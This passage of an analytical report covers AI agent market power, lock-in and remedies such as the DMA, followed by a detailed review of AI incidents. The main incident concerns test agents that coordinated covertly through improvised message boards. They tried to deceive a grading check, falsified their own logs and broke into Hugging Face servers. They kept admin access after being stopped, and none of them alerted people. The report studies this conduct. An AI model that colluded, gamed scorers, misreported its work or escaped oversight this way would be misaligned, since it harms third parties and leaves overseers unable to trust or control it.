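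Suppose someone owns an Android phone and keeps their email, calendar and photos with Google. Google's agent can work with all of these from the first day, while a rival has to persuade the user to install it and connect each account. After a year, the user's agent also has a record of which airline they prefer and which colleagues they answer first. A rival would have to be enough of an improvement to make up for losing both the built-in access and that record.

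This lock-in might become the main source of market power. Von Thun, who also worked on the report, argues that models are increasingly interchangeable for most tasks, so developers are looking for other ways to keep customers. The company that owns a popular agent could charge shops a commission, favour its partners' products in the agent's recommendations, or set prices using the agent's data about the buyer. Colville adds that the owner could influence which news people see.

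The agent's owner may also control which outside services it uses. Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* describes the directories that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have built into their assistants. Many services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also support. A restaurant-booking service can use MCP to connect to several assistants without building a separate link for each. But MCP does not determine which booking service an assistant recommends, and a company can support it while still restricting which services its directory lists.

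### Services that block outside agents

An agent is of little use if shops and banks refuse to deal with it. Meta's personal agent, Muse, had about 900,000 downloads in six days, but Amazon blocked it from shopping on its site. According to Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site*, Amazon cites security and privacy, since it cannot be sure that an agent is carrying out a real customer's wishes. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, and agents do not look at advertisements.

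Other companies have set similar limits. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking flights and that Yelp allows only agents in its paid data programme. The head of JP Morgan Chase said that the bank would block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Lawfare describes a similar case in business software, where Salesforce changed its terms so that Glean, an AI search tool, could not use data from Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service.

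Some of these restrictions protect a dominant platform, while others may prevent one from forming. When Meta keeps other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp, its own assistant gains. When an airline or a bank refuses every outside agent, no single agent can give customers access to every service. The market may divide, with each agent working with a different set of partners, and customers might need several agents, just as they now pay for several streaming services. Meta has already made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy.

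### The case that agents will stay competitive

Owning a platform does not guarantee a successful agent. Meta launched one of the most popular agents without controlling a major phone operating system, while Apple, which owns the iPhone, is still struggling with Siri. In coding, Cursor took a large share of the market despite Microsoft's early lead with Copilot. Six companies offer personal agents, and von Thun accepts that the market is still competitive.

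Menlo estimates that established companies receive 91% of spending on AI tools for IT departments and 68% for human resources, but only 4% for coding. In a16z's survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers, partly because their products fit existing systems better. This suggests that new companies do better when an agent can work on a separate task than when it depends on systems that someone else controls. Personal agents need access to many such systems, so the coding market may be a poor guide to how the market for personal agents will develop.

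An agent does not have to come from the same company as its model. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* describes an open-source agent that can run on different models. If a model's developer raises its prices, a user can switch models and keep the agent, but users also take on more responsibility for security. Such projects depend on outside services to grant them access, and larger companies can hire their leaders, as OpenAI did with OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger.

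### Remedies and what authorities have done

Many proposed remedies are meant to make switching easier. Interoperability rules would require platforms to let outside agents work with their services. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) divides this access into read access, which would let an authorised agent see a user's messages and files, and write access, which would let it send an email or make an appointment. A rival agent needs both kinds of access to replace the platform's own agent.

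Write access carries more risk than read access, because a deceived agent could take harmful actions as well as reveal information. One solution would be to hold the platform's agent and its rivals to the same security standard. A bank could then require confirmation for every large payment, but it could not exempt its own agent.

Interoperability can also help one agent become dominant. If every service had to accept every agent, users would no longer need more than one, and the best agent could take most of the market. Portability would limit this danger by letting users take their preferences and history to another agent, though the leading agent might still be very popular.

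Other proposals deal with whose interests an agent serves. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that agents should either act for their users or make clear when they are working for a company. This matters because an agent needs a lot of personal information to be useful. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* mentions financial records, health information and login credentials. A duty of loyalty could reduce the harm a dominant agent does, but it would not make the agent easier to replace.

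The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms that it designates. In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer consider the risks that a platform shuts out rival agents and that a powerful agent itself becomes a gatekeeper. They find the act surprisingly well suited to agents in the near term.

For example, their report explains that a gatekeeper with an operating system must let users uninstall a preinstalled agent unless it is essential, and must give outside agents the same access to hardware and software features as its own. It has to offer users a choice of agents only if its own agent is designated as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. The underlying foundation models are not a category the act regulates.

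Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, thinks it far from certain that the Digital Markets Act applies to AI agents, because their business models differ from those of the services it lists. ICLE warns in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* that rules written without AI in mind may soon be out of date. These doubts mostly concern duties on agents. The duties on operating systems apply to companies that are already gatekeepers, so they could help a new agent compete on a phone even if they did little to restrain that agent once it became dominant.

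After Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Italian Competition Authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply before a final decision. Tech Policy Press notes that this case was unusually visible because Meta blocked companies that already had access. A platform that never lets rivals in can have the same effect on competition without attracting an investigation.

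## Incident reports and what they show

Market shares show which companies customers rely on, while incident reports can show what happens when a supplier fails or when AI systems act together in ways nobody planned. For each incident, it helps to ask how many different models took part, which systems directed others, what the systems depended on, and how people regained control.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

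The best-documented case began when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability, and it launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

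Some agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

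| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store and others find similar notes |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity crashes the store, and OpenAI replaces it, erasing the messages |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up new message boards |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join the attack |
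| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role and stop the tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

### Leaders and assignments

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task, but it could do far more computation before its run ended. The first agent sent the second its notes and let it take over the research. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research staff member who worked on the investigation, writes in a summary with the same title that the second agent directed a significant fraction of the group's work.

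Most of that work was meant to make cheating look like a legitimate solution. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When METR checked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. By rough estimates, its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active.

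Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. One found working passwords and access keys left exposed on the internet. Another was the first to run commands on the company's servers and then became one of the main coordinators. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack, which they called "lanes".

Few agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer (the program that would grade their work) or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. An AI system classified the reasoning, and METR did not have time to check the results in detail.

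The agents also developed rules for shared work that let an agent declare a hold, veto a proposal or own a shared file. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent for taking over.

The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

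### What the agents called sacrifices

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to take part. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that it would honour its commitment. In another experiment, an agent tried to force its environment to restart and never reported back. The other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

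Many of these agents had less to lose than the word "sacrifice" implies, because they had seen the answer to their task in a way they thought would disqualify them, and so expected to fail whatever they did. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run after reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

Agents generally shared what they found, even when this did not help with their own tasks. METR found few explicit trades and no obvious free-riding (using the group's results without contributing). But the agent that invented one of the riskier experiments put its own task first. It removed the experiment from its run minutes before submitting, because it judged the danger to its task too great.

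### Centralisation or coordinated copies

As far as METR could tell, the agents in the attack ran on only two models. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Weighted by the number of agents, the effective number of models was about 1.1. Understanding AI calls the agents "mostly clones", and Baronchelli describes them as "one population with one owner".

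The agents' similarity helps to explain how they coordinated so quickly. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them. Agents also invented the same things independently. Another message board appeared about five hours before the main one, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes.

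OpenAI's later review found that training had also encouraged this behaviour, because agents had occasionally collaborated through improvised channels and received rewards that reinforced the habit. This may be why erasing the first board had so little effect. Testing resumed on the evening of 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained this way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to use deception to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

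The large number of agents did not make it likely that one would report the others. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting people, and none of them did. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of alerting people, the chance that none would do so would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Either the chance was much lower for every agent, or their decisions were not independent. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part, but this did not stop the others.

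Communication was centralised, since most of it ran through one message board, but the board was a misused part of an ordinary software service, not an AI system. The agents also relied on shared tools and on another company's computing environment, which they had broken into and used to reach the internet. Losing either the tools or the environment would probably have hurt the group more than losing any one agent, because agents routinely posted their methods and files for others to use.

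Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Activity then fell sharply, but so many ordinary agents had stopped at the same time that the fall cannot be attributed to the loss of the coordinators. The event therefore only resembles the test missing from the experiments on emergent leaders, in which researchers would remove just the most prominent agents. By 13 July, a different agent had become an important coordinator of those that remained.

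The incident is therefore better described as coordination among near-identical copies, with temporary leaders, than as the rise of a dominant agent. The group could also do less than its number of agents suggests. According to Understanding AI, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that a group of *N* GPT-5.6 Sol agents speeds up work in proportion to *N* raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. If that applied here, 700 agents would have worked about 26 to 98 times as fast as one.

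### How people regained control

Hugging Face cut the remaining agents off from its systems about two days after the main attack began. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

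OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After the crash on 4 July, staff found that someone or something had taken over the package store, and they repaired it. But the incident responders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, so testing resumed.

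The agents' work also remained in place after many of them had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to stop the agents and remove what they had left behind. On 20 July, it disabled 311 repositories used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

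Having a single owner made the shutdown easier, because OpenAI could stop the tests, block the benchmark and restrict access to the model without anyone else's agreement. Even so, it did not find and shut down another version from the same model family until 29 July, four days after it had stopped all use of the main model.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. In this case, for example, OpenAI went nearly two weeks without control over what these agents were doing, but it could still switch them off once it knew about them.

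### When a model or provider stops working

In other incidents, people lost access to a system they depended on. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026 involved a single model, and customers depended on its developer for access. Because the model was so new, customers could in principle return to what they had used before. A suspension after two years would be harder for them, because by then they might have built their products around the model and let their other contracts lapse.

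Outages involve the same dependence on a provider, but they usually end when the provider fixes the fault. ChatGPT failed or ran slowly for much of 10 June 2025. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine update that disconnected many of its servers from the network. A customer with access to another company's model could have switched to it that day.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. The two services use different models from competing developers, but both relied on Cloudflare, so someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once. To protect against this kind of fault, a backup needs a different network provider as well as a different model.

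Providers' incident reports typically record when service returned, but not which customers switched, what they switched to or how quickly. Data from OpenRouter could help answer these questions. Without such data, an outage shows that people depended on a provider, but not how much.

The failures of Amazon's online shop in March 2026 are harder to classify. Software changes that engineers made with AI may have contributed to them, but Amazon disputes this. Even if AI did contribute, that would not mean an AI system controlled the shop, because engineers can reverse a faulty change whoever wrote it. Dependence would be a concern if Amazon could no longer find or repair such faults without the same AI tools. Outsiders would need Amazon's records of the changes to determine whether AI contributed or whether the company depends on it.

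### Gaps in the evidence

These cases are known because something went wrong. The Hugging Face attack became public because it harmed another company. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and outsiders might never have heard about the messages without the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all major AI companies and wants developers to log such incidents systematically.

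Developers also control much of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start of the review period, but almost all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Its remit did not cover the earlier message boards in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

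Access to more records made a large difference to METR's findings. On its second visit, METR had about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set, bringing coverage to a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR discovered only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 records contained falsifications, though all the ones METR found were small, obvious tests.

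There was far too much material for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. METR noticed no deliberate deception, but could not rule it out. A model from another developer might have caught some of these errors, but METR would still have depended on OpenAI for the records.

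The two main reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's analysis suggests that about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records, although the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not have removed the agents' reason to investigate the scorer.

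OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of circumstances. It reports from its own preliminary tests, which METR did not check, that models' tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that its customers use. OpenAI also found that probing of systems outside the assigned task became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, which suggests the problem was not confined to one unlucky test.

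### Whether any system gained lasting control

None of these incidents shows one AI system gaining lasting control over AI systems with independent owners, meaning that it kept determining what they did even after their owners tried to stop it. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. But this gave them access to computers, not control of Hugging Face's AI agents, and Hugging Face removed them within days. The agents that did follow a coordinator belonged to the same company and mostly ran on the same model. In the suspension and the outages, companies and their staff had the power to restore service.

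Incident reports so far are only weak evidence that one agent is unlikely to take control of others. Baronchelli expects agents from different owners to deal with one another routinely in future, so agents have had little opportunity to take control in this way. Incident reports are also a poor way to detect gradual dependence. If an orchestrator did its job well while its users slowly lost the ability to replace it, there would be no incident to report until it failed or its owner withdrew it.
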